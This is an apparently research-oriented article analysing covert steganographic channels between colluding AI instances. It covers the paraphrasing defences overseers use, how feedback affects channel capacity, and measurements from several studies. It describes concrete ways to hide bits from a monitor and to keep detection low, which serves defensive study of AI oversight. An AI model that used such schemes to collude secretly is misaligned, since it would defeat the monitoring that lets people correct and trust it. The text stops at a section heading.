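# Whether feedback lets colluding AI instances raise the capacity of a covert channel

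## Hidden messages between AI instances, and what channel capacity means

A covert channel is a way of passing information through messages or actions meant for another purpose. For example, two friends might agree that mentioning rain on a postcard means "sell the house." Security researchers have long studied such channels in human correspondence and computer systems, and more recently in language models. Companies now let several AI instances (running copies of one model, or of different models) share a task by writing to one another in ordinary text, and a person or a program often checks that text for anything improper. A message hidden in the choice of words could get past this check. How much the instances can hide may depend on whether they get some information about what happened to their earlier messages. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, calls this feedback.

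### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of this situation is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and delivers only those that look innocent, so they have to hide the plan inside them. In Simmons's version, the warden allows the letters because he hopes to slip in a forged one and have a prisoner believe it.

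*On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the puzzle to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly send the forbidden information. This kind of hiding is called steganography. It conceals that a message exists, whereas cryptography conceals only what the message means. A letter in cipher would keep the escape plan secret but still land both prisoners in solitary confinement. The paper also follows a rule from cryptography in assuming that the warden knows the hiding method and lacks only a secret key that the prisoners share.

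A passive warden only reads the messages he carries, while an active warden also alters them. Postal censors in the twentieth century acted as active wardens when they reworded telegrams in case the exact wording was a signal.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prisoners with AI agents and the warden with a monitor, which may be software, a human or both. The paper's passive monitor reads every message, and a stronger version also inspects the agents' internal states and simulates their behaviour. Its active monitor can insert its own messages or change those states. We can call any of these monitors an overseer. An overseer that uses a paraphraser, a model that rewords each message before the partner reads it, is active.

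The prisoners want to escape, but the agents could collude secretly without any intention to deceive. Motwani and colleagues split an agent's objective into a primary goal, such as the return on a portfolio, and a set of conditions, such as not committing fraud. Suppose that agents do better on the primary goal by colluding, and lose on the conditions only when someone catches them. Secret collusion then scores higher than honest work, because it does better on the goal and equally well on the conditions. It also scores higher than open collusion, which does equally well on the goal but incurs the penalty. (They also claim that honest work beats open collusion, but this holds only if the penalty outweighs the gain.) Optimising for a badly specified objective would therefore be enough to produce secret collusion, provided the agents are able to hide messages.

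Motwani and colleagues found that the models of the time had limited but rising skill at passing hidden messages, with GPT-4 well ahead of its predecessors. Those models are now several generations old. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 overview of the field, reports that, in the same line of work, success rates rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, a result that matters for copies of one model.

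OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both report that agents under test at OpenAI exchanged messages through shared online spaces in 2026. This is evidence that agents will communicate where nobody has allowed it, but the messages were in readable words and not hidden in other text, so they provide no evidence about the agents' skill at steganography. Covert coordination also doesn't always require altered wording. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes work by Guo and colleagues in which every message was true and harmless on its own, while the sequence carried the coordinating signal. The agents hid information in their choice of what to mention, which left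 no odd phrasing for a detector to find.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

To ask how much two instances can hide, one needs a measure of information. Claude Shannon supplied it in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The starting point is entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If a source produces symbol x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

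H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Shannon's example is a source of four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, whose entropy is 1.75 bits. This means that a long text from the source needs at least 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, which is what it takes if the letters are written as 0, 10, 110 and 111. A source that can produce only one message has an entropy of zero. Likewise, an AI instance with only one acceptable thing to write, and only one acceptable wording for it, has no room to hide anything.

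A channel is anything that turns what a sender puts in into what a receiver gets. Mathematically it is a table of probabilities, one for each output given each input. Call the input X and the output Y. After seeing Y the receiver may still be unsure about X, and the conditional entropy H(X|Y) measures the uncertainty that remains. Subtracting it from the original uncertainty gives the mutual information between input and output, the amount that seeing Y has told the receiver about X:

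I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

This amount depends on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity C is the largest value of I(X;Y) over all choices of those frequencies, so it depends only on the channel, not on the particular sender.

Take the binary symmetric channel, which accepts a 0 or a 1 and flips it with a fixed probability, here 11%. Since 89% of the bits arrive intact, one might put the capacity at 0.89 bit per use. Shannon disposed of this guess with an extreme case. If the channel flips half of all bits, half still arrive correctly, yet the receiver could do equally well by ignoring the channel and tossing a coin. What the guess leaves out is that the receiver does not know which bits are wrong. The uncertainty about whether a given bit has flipped is

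h(0.11) = −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bit.

This channel carries the most information when both inputs are equally frequent. H(X) is then 1 bit and H(X|Y) is 0.50 bit, so the capacity is about 0.5 bit per use. Shannon also interpreted H(X|Y) as the amount of correction the receiver needs. Here, an observer who could see both ends would have to send the receiver about 500 bits of corrections for every 1,000 bits transmitted.

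Capacity matters because it is the limit on reliable communication. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, some code makes the probability of error as small as desired, and that no code does so at any rate above capacity. Simply repeating each bit reduces errors too, but it lowers the rate. If a sender transmits each bit three times over the 11% channel and the receiver takes the majority, the chance of a wrong bit falls to about 3.4% and the rate falls to a third of a bit per use. Sending each bit five times lowers the error to about 1.1% and the rate to a fifth of a bit. Pushing the error towards zero this way pushes the rate towards zero as well, so approaching capacity with few errors requires better codes.

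The proof works by counting input sequences. In 1,000 uses of the 11% channel, the sender has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible input sequences, and a typical output could have come from about 2⁵⁰⁰ of them. To send 0.4 bit per use, the pair needs 2⁴⁰⁰ messages and assigns each one an input sequence at random. The expected number of wrong messages among the 2⁵⁰⁰ candidates for a typical output is then about 2⁴⁰⁰ × 2⁵⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the receiver almost always finds a single message that fits. Most of the remaining errors come from blocks with unusually many flips, which become rarer as blocks get longer. At 0.6 bit per use, the same calculation gives about 2¹⁰⁰ wrong messages that fit, so the receiver can't tell which message was sent.

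This argument requires that the blocks be long and that the sender and receiver share a code, which specifies which signal stands for which message. Prisoners who conferred before their arrest easily meet the second condition, but AI instances that have never communicated in private may not.

For hidden messages, the input is the sender's choice among innocent-looking wordings, and the noise is any change made to the text before it reaches the receiver. Suppose an instance can choose between two equally natural wordings, and a rewriting step swaps them 11% of the time. This is the binary symmetric channel again, and its capacity is half a bit per choice. If the rewriter instead picks a wording by its own habits, regardless of what the sender chose, input and output are independent and the capacity of that choice is zero. Defences based on paraphrasing are meant to produce this independence.

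### Four signals that go by the name of feedback

In information theory, feedback is information about earlier outputs or their effects that reaches the sender before it chooses its next input. Information that arrives after the last message doesn't count, because it can no longer affect what the sender transmits. Colluding instances might receive at least four such signals, which differ considerably in what they reveal and how much.

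The most informative feedback is the text as delivered. If a paraphraser rewrites a message and the result appears in a transcript that all agents can read, the sender learns exactly what its partner received. This case fits the formal definition of a code with feedback in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, where each input may depend on the message and all earlier outputs. The best-known theorem on feedback also assumes this setting. Shannon showed in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956) that feedback does not change the capacity of a memoryless channel, in which each output depends only on the current input. The setting is plausible for AI agents. Motwani and colleagues model agents that write to a shared message log, where the sender of a message sees it along with everyone else. The system's designer decides whether the log shows the text before or after rewriting.

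An instance may not see its own text again and yet see what its partner writes back. Anderson and Petitcolas retell a wartime anecdote that shows how much a reply can give away. A censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the answer came back: "is father dead or deceased?" From that reply the first sender could infer which word had arrived, and that someone had tampered with it. (The censor, for his part, could infer that the exact word mattered.)

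Unlike a view of the delivered text, a reply must also pass through the overseer, who may reword it, and it takes up messages that could have carried something else. *Two-Way Communication Channels* (Shannon, 1961) gives the general model, in which each side chooses its next input from its own message and everything it has received so far. Its examples show that how much replying reduces the forward rate depends on the channel. In one, each end receives the sum of the two input bits (with 1 + 1 counting as 0). Each side can subtract its own bit to read the other's, so both directions run at a full bit per use. In another, one side can send only while the other holds its input fixed, much as with a push-to-talk radio. The two rates then sum to at most one bit per use, so spending a third of the time on replies reduces the forward rate by a third.

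Both instances may also learn whether their joint task succeeded, but this gives them far less information. A success-or-failure result has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so over a task of 200 messages it supplies at most 0.005 bit per message. It is also an ambiguous sign of whether the hidden message got through, since a task can succeed even if the message was lost, or fail even if it arrived. The result tends to come after the exchange is over, when it can help only with the next task. This feedback is unusual in that both instances see the same result without either having to send it.

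The last signal is the overseer's verdict. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2007), the warden tests whether a text fits the statistics of innocent texts. If it does not, he ends the exchange and punishes the prisoners; if it does, he passes it on, with or without added noise. A prisoner who sees the correspondence continue therefore learns that his texts have passed the test, but not what his partner received. This may be a good guide to avoiding suspicion, though it is a poor guide to correcting errors. An unfavourable verdict may also come too late to be of use, because in this model the warden then ends the exchange.

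### Rate, reliability and detectability

Whether feedback helps the colluders depends on what counts as a better hidden message. Wang and Moulin list four attributes of a steganographic code. Payload is the number of hidden bits, robustness is how dependably the receiver decodes them through noise, and detectability is how well the warden can tell that a message is there. The fourth is closeness to an original text that someone else supplied, which doesn't matter when the sender composes the text freely. An AI instance writing its own messages has nearly that freedom, though it still has a task to do.

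Rate is payload per use of the channel, and capacity is the upper limit on rate. Reliability is the probability of correct decoding after a given number of uses. Capacity describes what codes can achieve as blocks grow without bound, so it is a poor guide to reliability in short exchanges. It may not matter to two instances that exchange twenty messages. If they need to agree on a single yes or no, the relevant measure is how soon they can be 99% sure of it.

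Detectability needs a measure of its own, and the usual one is relative entropy. Let P(x) be the probability that a colluding sender produces text x, and Q(x) the probability that an honest one does. The relative entropy of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are identical, so that no statistical test can tell the senders apart, and it grows as the distributions diverge. Suppose honest writers use two wordings equally often and a colluder uses them 60% and 40% of the time. The relative entropy is about 0.03 bit per choice, far too little for an overseer to notice from one choice. Over 100 independent choices it adds up to about 2.9 bits, and the imbalance starts to become noticeable. Colluders who want to stay hidden therefore have to keep the total for the whole exchange within a limit, the detection budget δ. Wang and Moulin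 criticise an earlier definition of perfect security because it required only that relative entropy divided by the length of the text tend to zero. Under that definition, the total can keep growing until the overseer hardly ever errs.

The three quantities trade off against one another, but not in a fixed ratio. Wang and Moulin describe a scheme in which the sender searches through innocent texts for one that fits the message under an agreed rule. The scheme is perfectly undetectable, but each extra bit roughly doubles the search, which keeps the rate extremely low. They then prove that a positive rate is possible with perfect undetectability in a model where the innocent text consists of independent samples from a known distribution and the prisoners share a secret key. Ordinary prose does not fit this model, and the overseer never knows exactly what honest instances would have written.

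Feedback could therefore affect rate, reliability and detectability differently. Any of the four signals might raise the rate, which is the number of hidden bits per message that a pair can sustain over a long exchange. A pair that can see how its messages fared might need fewer of them to deliver a short hidden message reliably. The sender might also use what it learns to stay closer to honest traffic, or its adjustments might leave a pattern that an overseer can find. A defence that caps the hidden bits per message addresses only the rate, and colluders who need one bit at the right moment may never come near the cap.

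## What paraphrasing is assumed to remove

Paraphrasing is a defence meant to reduce the rate at which a covert channel carries information. The overseer sends each message through a paraphraser and delivers only the reworded version. Suppose two agents have agreed that "we should start soon" means yes and "we ought to begin shortly" means no. If the paraphraser turns both into "it is nearly time to start", the receiver learns nothing. The overseer does not have to know about the agreement or pick out the suspicious message, so paraphrasing can destroy even a hidden message that a detector might miss.

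For paraphrasing to work, the hidden message must lie in the wording rather than the content, and the paraphraser must replace the wording rather than lightly edit it. The paraphraser also must not collude with the agents. A capable model might recognise a hidden message and carry it over into the new text, so *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) calls for a paraphraser too weak to read what stronger models hide. The agents must still be able to do their jobs with the rewritten messages.

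### Choosing a meaning, then a wording

Motwani and colleagues formalize the idea by treating writing as two random steps. In a given context, the sender first draws a meaning, which they call a fact, and then draws a wording for it. They assume only that these steps would yield the same texts with the same probabilities as a language model, which actually produces text piece by piece. An ideal paraphraser then draws a new wording for the same meaning, without regard to the words the sender chose.

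Suppose an agent reviews a program, finds eight equally minor faults, and has room in its message to mention only one. Its choice of fault determines what the message means, while choosing between "the loop runs once too often" and "there is one iteration too many" affects only the wording. An ideal paraphraser erases the choice of wording but preserves the choice of fault, because naming a different fault would change the content of the review.

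Now let W be the hidden message, M the meaning the sender picks, and T the text that reaches the receiver. With an ideal paraphraser, W can influence T only by way of M. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, covers exactly this situation: T cannot carry more information about W than M does. The proof takes two lines. The information that M and T together give about W can be split up in two ways,

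I(W;M,T) = I(W;M) + I(W;T|M) = I(W;T) + I(W;M|T).

The term I(W;T|M) is what the text adds about the hidden message for someone who already knows the meaning. It is zero, because the paraphraser chose the words without looking at anything except the meaning. The term I(W;M|T) cannot be negative. It follows that I(W;T) is at most I(W;M). And since I(W;M) = H(M) − H(M|W), it is at most H(M), so

I(W;T) ≤ I(W;M) ≤ H(M).

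The entropy of the meanings, H(M), is the semantic ceiling. For the code reviewer it is at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per message, however many wordings are possible. If each fault had 1,000 natural descriptions, a sender could choose among 8,000 texts and convey almost 13 bits without a paraphraser. The ideal paraphraser would remove about ten of those bits and leave three.

In this example the colluders can reach the ceiling by numbering the faults from 000 to 111 in advance. The sender mentions the fault whose number matches the three bits it wants to send, and the receiver can recover them however the paraphraser words the message. Guo and colleagues studied coordination through true and harmless messages, which also depends on what the agents mention, so an ideal paraphraser would let it through too.

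Motwani and colleagues calculate the ceiling from the meanings that the model normally produces, so it depends on how often each meaning occurs. Suppose honest reviewers mention one fault half the time and divide the other half equally among the remaining seven. The entropy is then 2.4 bits, which is the most a colluder can hide in a message while keeping to those frequencies. A colluder who uses all eight faults equally often gets the full 3 bits, but its reviews differ from honest ones by a relative entropy of about 0.46 bit each. After ten messages the total is about 4.6 bits, which is more than the colluder in the earlier example built up over 100 choices by using two wordings 60% and 40% of the time. The extra 0.6 bit per message therefore carries a considerable risk of detection.

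### Where the ceiling stops being a limit

The ceiling applies to each message, so over a task of 200 messages, 3 bits each could add up to 600 bits, or about 75 characters of ordinary text. The ceiling also rises with the length of the message. If the reviewer has room for all eight faults and may list them in any order, there are 40,320 possible orders, which gives a ceiling of about 15 bits.

This assumes that order is part of the meaning, which is not always clear. An overseer might decide that it isn't and have the paraphraser shuffle every list, which would be harmless for a list of minor faults but not for a list of instructions. Motwani and colleagues point out that an agent's order of work may depend on events that the overseer can't observe. The overseer then can't tell whether the agent chose an order for the task or as a signal. Lowering the ceiling would require a paraphraser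 that understands the task nearly as well as the agents do.

For a real paraphraser, H(M) is not a ceiling at all. A real paraphraser starts from the sender's sentence and tends to keep some of it. If S is the wording the sender wrote, the limit becomes

I(W;T) ≤ H(M) + I(S;T|M),

where the last term is the amount of the original wording that survives rewriting. Small leaks can make this term large. Suppose a message contains 50 places where the sender can choose between two equally natural words, and the paraphraser leaves the choice as it was 70% of the time and switches it 30% of the time. Each choice is then a binary symmetric channel with a capacity of only 0.12 bit. Fifty of them add up to about 6 bits, twice the code reviewer's semantic ceiling. So a paraphraser can remove almost 90% of the 50 bits that these word choices could otherwise carry, and still leave more room for hidden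 messages in the wording than in the choice of fault.

Motwani and colleagues argue that no sender will reach the ceiling on average, partly because steganographic algorithms are imperfect and language is ambiguous. "She has wings" may be a metaphor or a description of a bird, and a receiver who can't tell which was intended loses the bits that depended on it. The task also limits what a sender can hide. If an agent has to report whether a test passed, its message has some entropy, but the agent can't use it to hide information without sometimes giving a false report. It can hide information without misreporting only when the task allows more than one meaning.

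The ceiling therefore describes an idealised defence, and it doesn't show how much colluders can actually send. It also assumes that the sender gets no feedback. The next section considers whether letting the sender see the delivered text would raise the ceiling.

### Bits that survived in 2023

Roger and Greenblatt made an early attempt to measure how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They were concerned that a single model might hide steps of its reasoning in its text and read them back later, but they tested this with a separate sender and receiver, so the results also apply to two instances. The sender answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answer, and the receiver tried to recover the string. Models of the time were poor at inventing hiding schemes, so the researchers built six, two of them adapted from methods for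 watermarking AI text. They hoped this would overestimate what a model could do unaided.

To turn success rates into bits, they counted how often the whole string arrived intact. If the string has n bits and a fraction f of the attempts succeed, their estimate of the capacity is

C = n − h(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1),

where h(f) is the uncertainty about whether a given attempt succeeds. The formula treats every failure as total, as if the receiver had ended up with a random wrong string. A 30-bit string that gets through 5% of the time, for example, counts as about 1.2 bits per answer. This is an underestimate, since a string with one wrong bit still contains a lot of information. The researchers tried two other approximations, however, and found that the choice made little difference.

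Before paraphrasing, some of the schemes hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, nearly all hid fewer than 2 bits, and only those that harmed the answers most hid more than 1. The answers averaged between roughly 0.75 and 1.3 kilobytes, which fits the paper's headline figure of at most 3 bits per kilobyte. For comparison, when Llama 2, one of the models in the study, wrote a single answer to a general question, its random choices had an entropy of about 783 bits. The schemes used only a small part of this even before paraphrasing, so the figure indicates how much room there was for hidden information, not how much paraphrasing removed.

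Roger and Greenblatt concluded that hidden reasoning would be mostly useless at 3 bits per kilobyte. That seems right for a model that must fit its hidden steps into a single answer, but it is less reassuring for two agents that keep writing to each other. At that rate, a megabyte of messages carries 3,000 bits, which is several sentences of plain text.

An appendix to the paper shows why the remaining capacity is hard to eliminate. Suppose the receiver and the paraphraser each independently detect a hidden n-bit message with probability q. The message gets through when the receiver detects it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is roughly nq(1 − q). With a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits per answer, even though the paraphraser misses only one message in ten. The researchers therefore added a check that penalised suspicious-looking answers. One scheme, adjusted to avoid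 the check, still carried about 2 bits per answer through the paraphraser.

The schemes were also devised by people, in limited time and mostly with fairly simple ideas. Roger and Greenblatt note that a more advanced model, after long training, might find regularities of language that people would not think of. They also expected paraphrasing to have trouble wherever the sender makes a large choice that the paraphraser can't remake. If the sender illustrates an abstract idea with an example, a weaker model may be unable to think of another that works as well. In code, it may be unable to tell whether two steps can safely be swapped. These are choices of meaning, which the semantic ceiling already allows. An overseer could limit them by penalising unusual choices, for instance by requiring the standard example of a phenomenon or a strict coding style.

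### The cost of rewriting

Rewriting every message can make the messages worse. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, it did almost no harm to explanations of maths problems, and GPT-3.5 kept nearly all of the benefit of using GPT-4's explanations instead of its own. On a broader set of questions, answer quality fell by 8%, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers to a reference answer. Rewriting also raised the price by 5% and the delay by about 50%, at the prices and speeds of October 2023. The delay is likely to matter more to a team of agents than to a single user, because each agent may have to wait for a rewritten message before starting.

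*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* found that paraphrasing did much more harm in a test using ChatDev, a system in which several AI agents take the roles of a software company's staff and write a program by talking to one another. The agents attempted five small programs ten times each under three conditions: no rewriting, a plain paraphraser, and a paraphraser that also saw the context. The last column leaves out one program, Painter.

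| Rewriting | Passed | Partly passed | Failed | Passed, without Painter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 50 | 19 | 16 | 8 of 40 |
| Plain | 4 of 50 | 16 | 30 | 4 of 40 |
| Context-aware | 3 of 50 | 14 | 33 | 2 of 40 |

The fall from 15 passes to 4 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 4 and 3 is too small to mean anything. Much of the fall comes from Painter, which passed seven times without rewriting and at most once with it. Passes also fell across the other four programs, but those numbers are too small to be conclusive on their own. Even when nobody interfered, the agents passed only 30% of the time.

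Motwani and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing can disrupt joint work by changing some of the content, so that the sender and receiver have different records of the conversation and each builds on its own version. Programming is especially sensitive to this because a function has to keep exactly the same name throughout. A better paraphraser would leave names unchanged, and more capable agents might recover from a muddled message. The ChatDev figures therefore measure how much particular paraphrasers harmed a particular team's work, and they may overstate the harm today.

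*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* concludes that simple paraphrasing offers an unacceptable trade-off, because it does this much damage and covert channels remain. The test supports only the claim about damage. It counted working programs, not hidden bits, so the claim that channels remain rests on the argument from semantic entropy. That argument is sound, but it gives no figure for ChatDev. In a tightly specified task the agents may have few acceptable things to say, which would put a low ceiling on the channel's capacity.

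The older results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different settings. Paraphrasing defeated nearly all of the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt tried, but they tested it on single answers where exact wording mattered little. It did serious harm to a team of agents whose work depended on exact wording. Teams of agents are where an overseer would most like to use paraphrasing, but they are also where the known harm is greatest and where there is the least evidence that it helps.

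### Measurements on newer models

Two papers from 2026 narrow this gap somewhat. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how often one GPT-5.6 agent could identify another's secret from four possibilities. Rewriting cut the success rate from 98.8% to 45%, where guessing would give 25%. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, the information conveyed fell from about 1.9 bits per message to about 0.14. The formula again underestimates what remains, but paraphrasing evidently removed most of the information.

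Paraphrasing did not remove all of the signal in this test, and it was not faithful to the original text either. Dineen and colleagues judged that only 28 of the 160 rewrites preserved the facts of an accurate original. Among those 28, the receiver still identified 12 secrets correctly, compared with about 7 expected from guessing. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the signal can survive a faithful rewrite. The agents had settled on their signals before the rewriting began. A later section looks at agents that face a paraphraser from the start.

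Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, tested the assumption about wording more directly. They trained a model to write loan application summaries that secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, and to decide on loans from those summaries alone. In their data, nationality determined the right decision, while the applicant's finances allowed an accuracy of only about 70%. Any accuracy above that after paraphrasing would show that the hidden information had survived. They used six encodings, two each in the text's formatting, wording and content.

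A mild paraphraser failed to remove five of the six encodings. At least one of the wording-based encodings must therefore have survived, although an ideal paraphraser would by definition have removed both. The same is true of formatting, which is not part of the meaning. An overseer could strip much of the formatting with simple rules, so this failure may be easy to repair. A more aggressive paraphraser weakened the encodings, but it also damaged information needed for the loan decision in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the encoding. The loss of accuracy is therefore hard to interpret, since the model may have lost the hidden signal, the honest content, or some of each.

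The problem affects AI companies' own safety tests. Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic checked whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had learned to hide reasoning in its text. The company paraphrased the model's written reasoning, trained one copy of an earlier version of the model on the original text and another on the paraphrase, and compared the two. Equal performance would suggest that the exact wording doesn't matter, but it would also occur if the paraphraser had left the hidden information in place.

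Anwar and colleagues also tried to train a better paraphraser. They measured how much more a text helped a model that could use the code than a monitor that couldn't, and rewarded a small paraphraser for closing this gap without changing the first model's answers. The paraphraser almost closed it, mainly by making the hidden content readable to the monitor instead of deleting it. An overseer might prefer this outcome, because it exposes the message and leaves the useful content intact. However, this was an easy test in which the model tracked coin flips using a handful of code words. The training also required a copy of the model that could already use the code, and an overseer facing unknown colluders would first have to find one.

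## Why feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel

Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, where each output depends only on the current input. On such a channel, letting a sender read its own messages after paraphrasing doesn't raise the capacity, even though the sender then knows which of its signals survived and can repeat only the ones that didn't.

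His theorem assumes complete feedback, which means the sender learns every output exactly before choosing the next input, as it would if it could read a shared log of the delivered texts.

### The proof

This proof follows the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding with feedback*. Let W be the hidden message, Xᵢ the input on the i-th use of the channel, Yᵢ the output, and Yⁱ⁻¹ all the outputs before the i-th. With complete feedback, the sender computes each input Xᵢ from W and Yⁱ⁻¹.

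What the receiver learns about W from n outputs is the sum of what each output adds to the earlier ones:

I(W;Yⁿ) = Σ I(W;Yᵢ|Yⁱ⁻¹).

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so each term is also the amount by which knowing W reduces the uncertainty about the next output:

I(W;Yᵢ|Yⁱ⁻¹) = H(Yᵢ|Yⁱ⁻¹) − H(Yᵢ|W,Yⁱ⁻¹).

The first uncertainty on the right is at most H(Yᵢ), because knowing the earlier outputs cannot make the next one harder to predict on average. The second is equal to H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ). Anyone who knows W and the earlier outputs can work out Xᵢ, and on a memoryless channel nothing else affects Yᵢ. Therefore

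I(W;Yᵢ|Yⁱ⁻¹) ≤ H(Yᵢ) − H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ) = I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ) ≤ C,

and adding up the n terms gives

I(W;Yⁿ) ≤ Σ I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ) ≤ nC.

Feedback lets the sender use some inputs more often after certain outputs. But C is already the largest value of I(X;Y) over all possible input frequencies, so adjusting them cannot raise I(X;Y) above C. Shannon proved this by fixing the outputs received so far and showing that the expected gain in information was at most C, whatever the probabilities of the sender's next input.

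A limit on information is also a limit on reliable communication. If the sender picks one of 2ᵏ equally likely messages and the receiver gets it wrong with probability ε, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

(1 − ε)k ≤ nC + h(ε).

The channel that flips 11% of bits has a capacity of half a bit per use. If a pair tried to send 600 bits in 1,000 uses, they would fail at least 16% of the time, however they used the feedback. A stronger result in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes implies that, at any fixed rate above this channel's capacity, the failure rate approaches 100% as blocks grow, even with feedback. Feedback cannot lower the capacity either, since the sender can ignore it.

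The theorem also covers weaker feedback, such as a partner's reply. If the reply depends only on what the partner received and on chance, a sender that could see the delivered text could generate an equally informative reply itself. Seeing the delivered text doesn't raise the capacity, so the reply can't either. Relying on an imperfect reply may even do harm. *The Information Flow and Capacity of Channels with Noisy Feedback* (Li and Elia, 2011) proves that typical codes that base their inputs on noisy feedback fall short of capacity on a memoryless channel. The receiver doesn't know what errors the sender saw in the feedback, so the sender's reactions to them look like extra noise.

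### When half the signals disappear

Suppose two agents use "we should start soon" for 1 and "we ought to begin shortly" for 0. A paraphraser changes a random half of these messages to "it is nearly time to start" and leaves the rest alone. The receiver either gets the right bit or knows that it is missing, which makes this an erasure channel. The receiver is uncertain about 1 bit before each message and is still uncertain half the time afterwards, so the capacity is 0.5 bit per message.

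With feedback, the pair can reach this rate by having the sender repeat each bit until it sees in the log that the bit has arrived. Half the bits arrive on the first attempt, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on. The average is two attempts per bit, so the rate is 0.5 bit per message, the same as the capacity without feedback. The sender can't do better because it finds out about a loss only after sending the message.

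The pair can reach the same rate without feedback, but it takes more work. They agree in advance on 1,000 random subsets of the message's 450 bits, and for each subset the sender transmits whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. About 500 of these signals arrive, which is nearly always enough for the receiver to solve for all 450 bits. The method fails for about one message in a thousand, when too few signals arrive. Resending lost bits with feedback would fail about as often if the pair were limited to 1,000 signals. Repeating every bit ten times would be simpler than sending these sums, but the rate would fall to 0.1, and more than a third of 450-bit messages would still lose at least one bit.

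So feedback reduces complexity in this case. Gallager and Nakiboğlu (2008), in *Variations on a theme by Schalkwijk and Kailath*, give the example of computer networks, which automatically resend data that did not arrive. This simplicity could matter to AI instances that have never conferred, since "repeat it until it gets through" is much easier to think of independently than a list of 1,000 subsets.

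Feedback also allows a fairly simple method when the receiver can't tell which bits are wrong. In a scheme that MIT OpenCourseWare describes, both sides keep track of how probable each message looks to the receiver. Before each use, the sender divides the messages into two groups of equal total probability and transmits a 0 or a 1 to indicate which group holds the true one. On the 11% channel, the output is correct 89% of the time, and the probability of the true message then rises by a factor of 0.89/0.5 = 1.78. The other 11% of the time it falls to 0.22 of its previous value. The average gain, measured in bits, is

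0.89 log₂ 1.78 + 0.11 log₂ 0.22 ≈ 0.74 − 0.24 = 0.50.

This rate is again the capacity. With feedback, sending one of 2⁵⁰⁰ messages takes about 1,000 channel uses, and a good code without feedback needs about as many for messages this long.

*To Feed or Not to Feed Back* (2010) calls Shannon's theorem a "pessimistic result", which is true for an engineer who hoped for a higher rate, but the theorem is reassuring for an overseer. A paraphraser that rewrites each message without regard to earlier ones is a memoryless channel, with the original message as its input and the delivered text as its output. If such a paraphraser has a capacity of 6 bits per message, 200 messages can reliably carry about 1,200 hidden bits, and letting the sender read the log does not increase that number.

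### Paraphrasers with a memory

A real paraphraser may not paraphrase each message independently. If it has called something a "loop" in one message, it may use the same word in later messages to keep the conversation coherent. Its output then depends on its earlier outputs as well as on the current message, so H(Yᵢ|W,Yⁱ⁻¹) need not equal H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ), and the proof no longer applies.

Without feedback, we can replace it with the mutual information between everything the sender wrote and everything the receiver got, but with feedback this can be badly wrong. Suppose a paraphraser ignores the sender's wording and picks one of two phrases by tossing a coin, so its capacity is zero. If the sender begins each message with the phrase the paraphraser delivered last time, the inputs and outputs have n − 1 bits of mutual information over n messages, yet the receiver has learned nothing from the sender.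 *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that mutual information measures correlation, and feedback creates correlation by letting outputs influence later inputs.

In 1990 the information theorist James Massey introduced a measure that leaves this influence out. He built on work by Hans Marko, who had studied two-way communication and applied his theory to the behaviour of a pair of monkeys. Massey's directed information from inputs to outputs is

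I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(Xⁱ;Yᵢ|Yⁱ⁻¹),

where Xⁱ stands for the first i inputs. Each term asks how much the inputs so far tell us about the next output. Ordinary mutual information would use all n inputs in every term, including later ones that may merely have copied that output. With the coin-tossing paraphraser, the directed information from sender to receiver is zero, as it should be.

Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, describe Massey's conservation law, which accounts for the difference:

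I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹→Xⁿ).

The last term measures what the earlier outputs contribute to the inputs. In the coin-tossing example, it accounts for all n − 1 bits. It is never negative, so directed information can't exceed mutual information.

Massey also showed that capacity with feedback cannot exceed the largest directed information per use. *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback* states that this limit reduces to Shannon's C when the channel is memoryless. The limit also applies to a paraphraser with a memory, a case Shannon's proof does not cover.

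### The semantic ceiling with feedback

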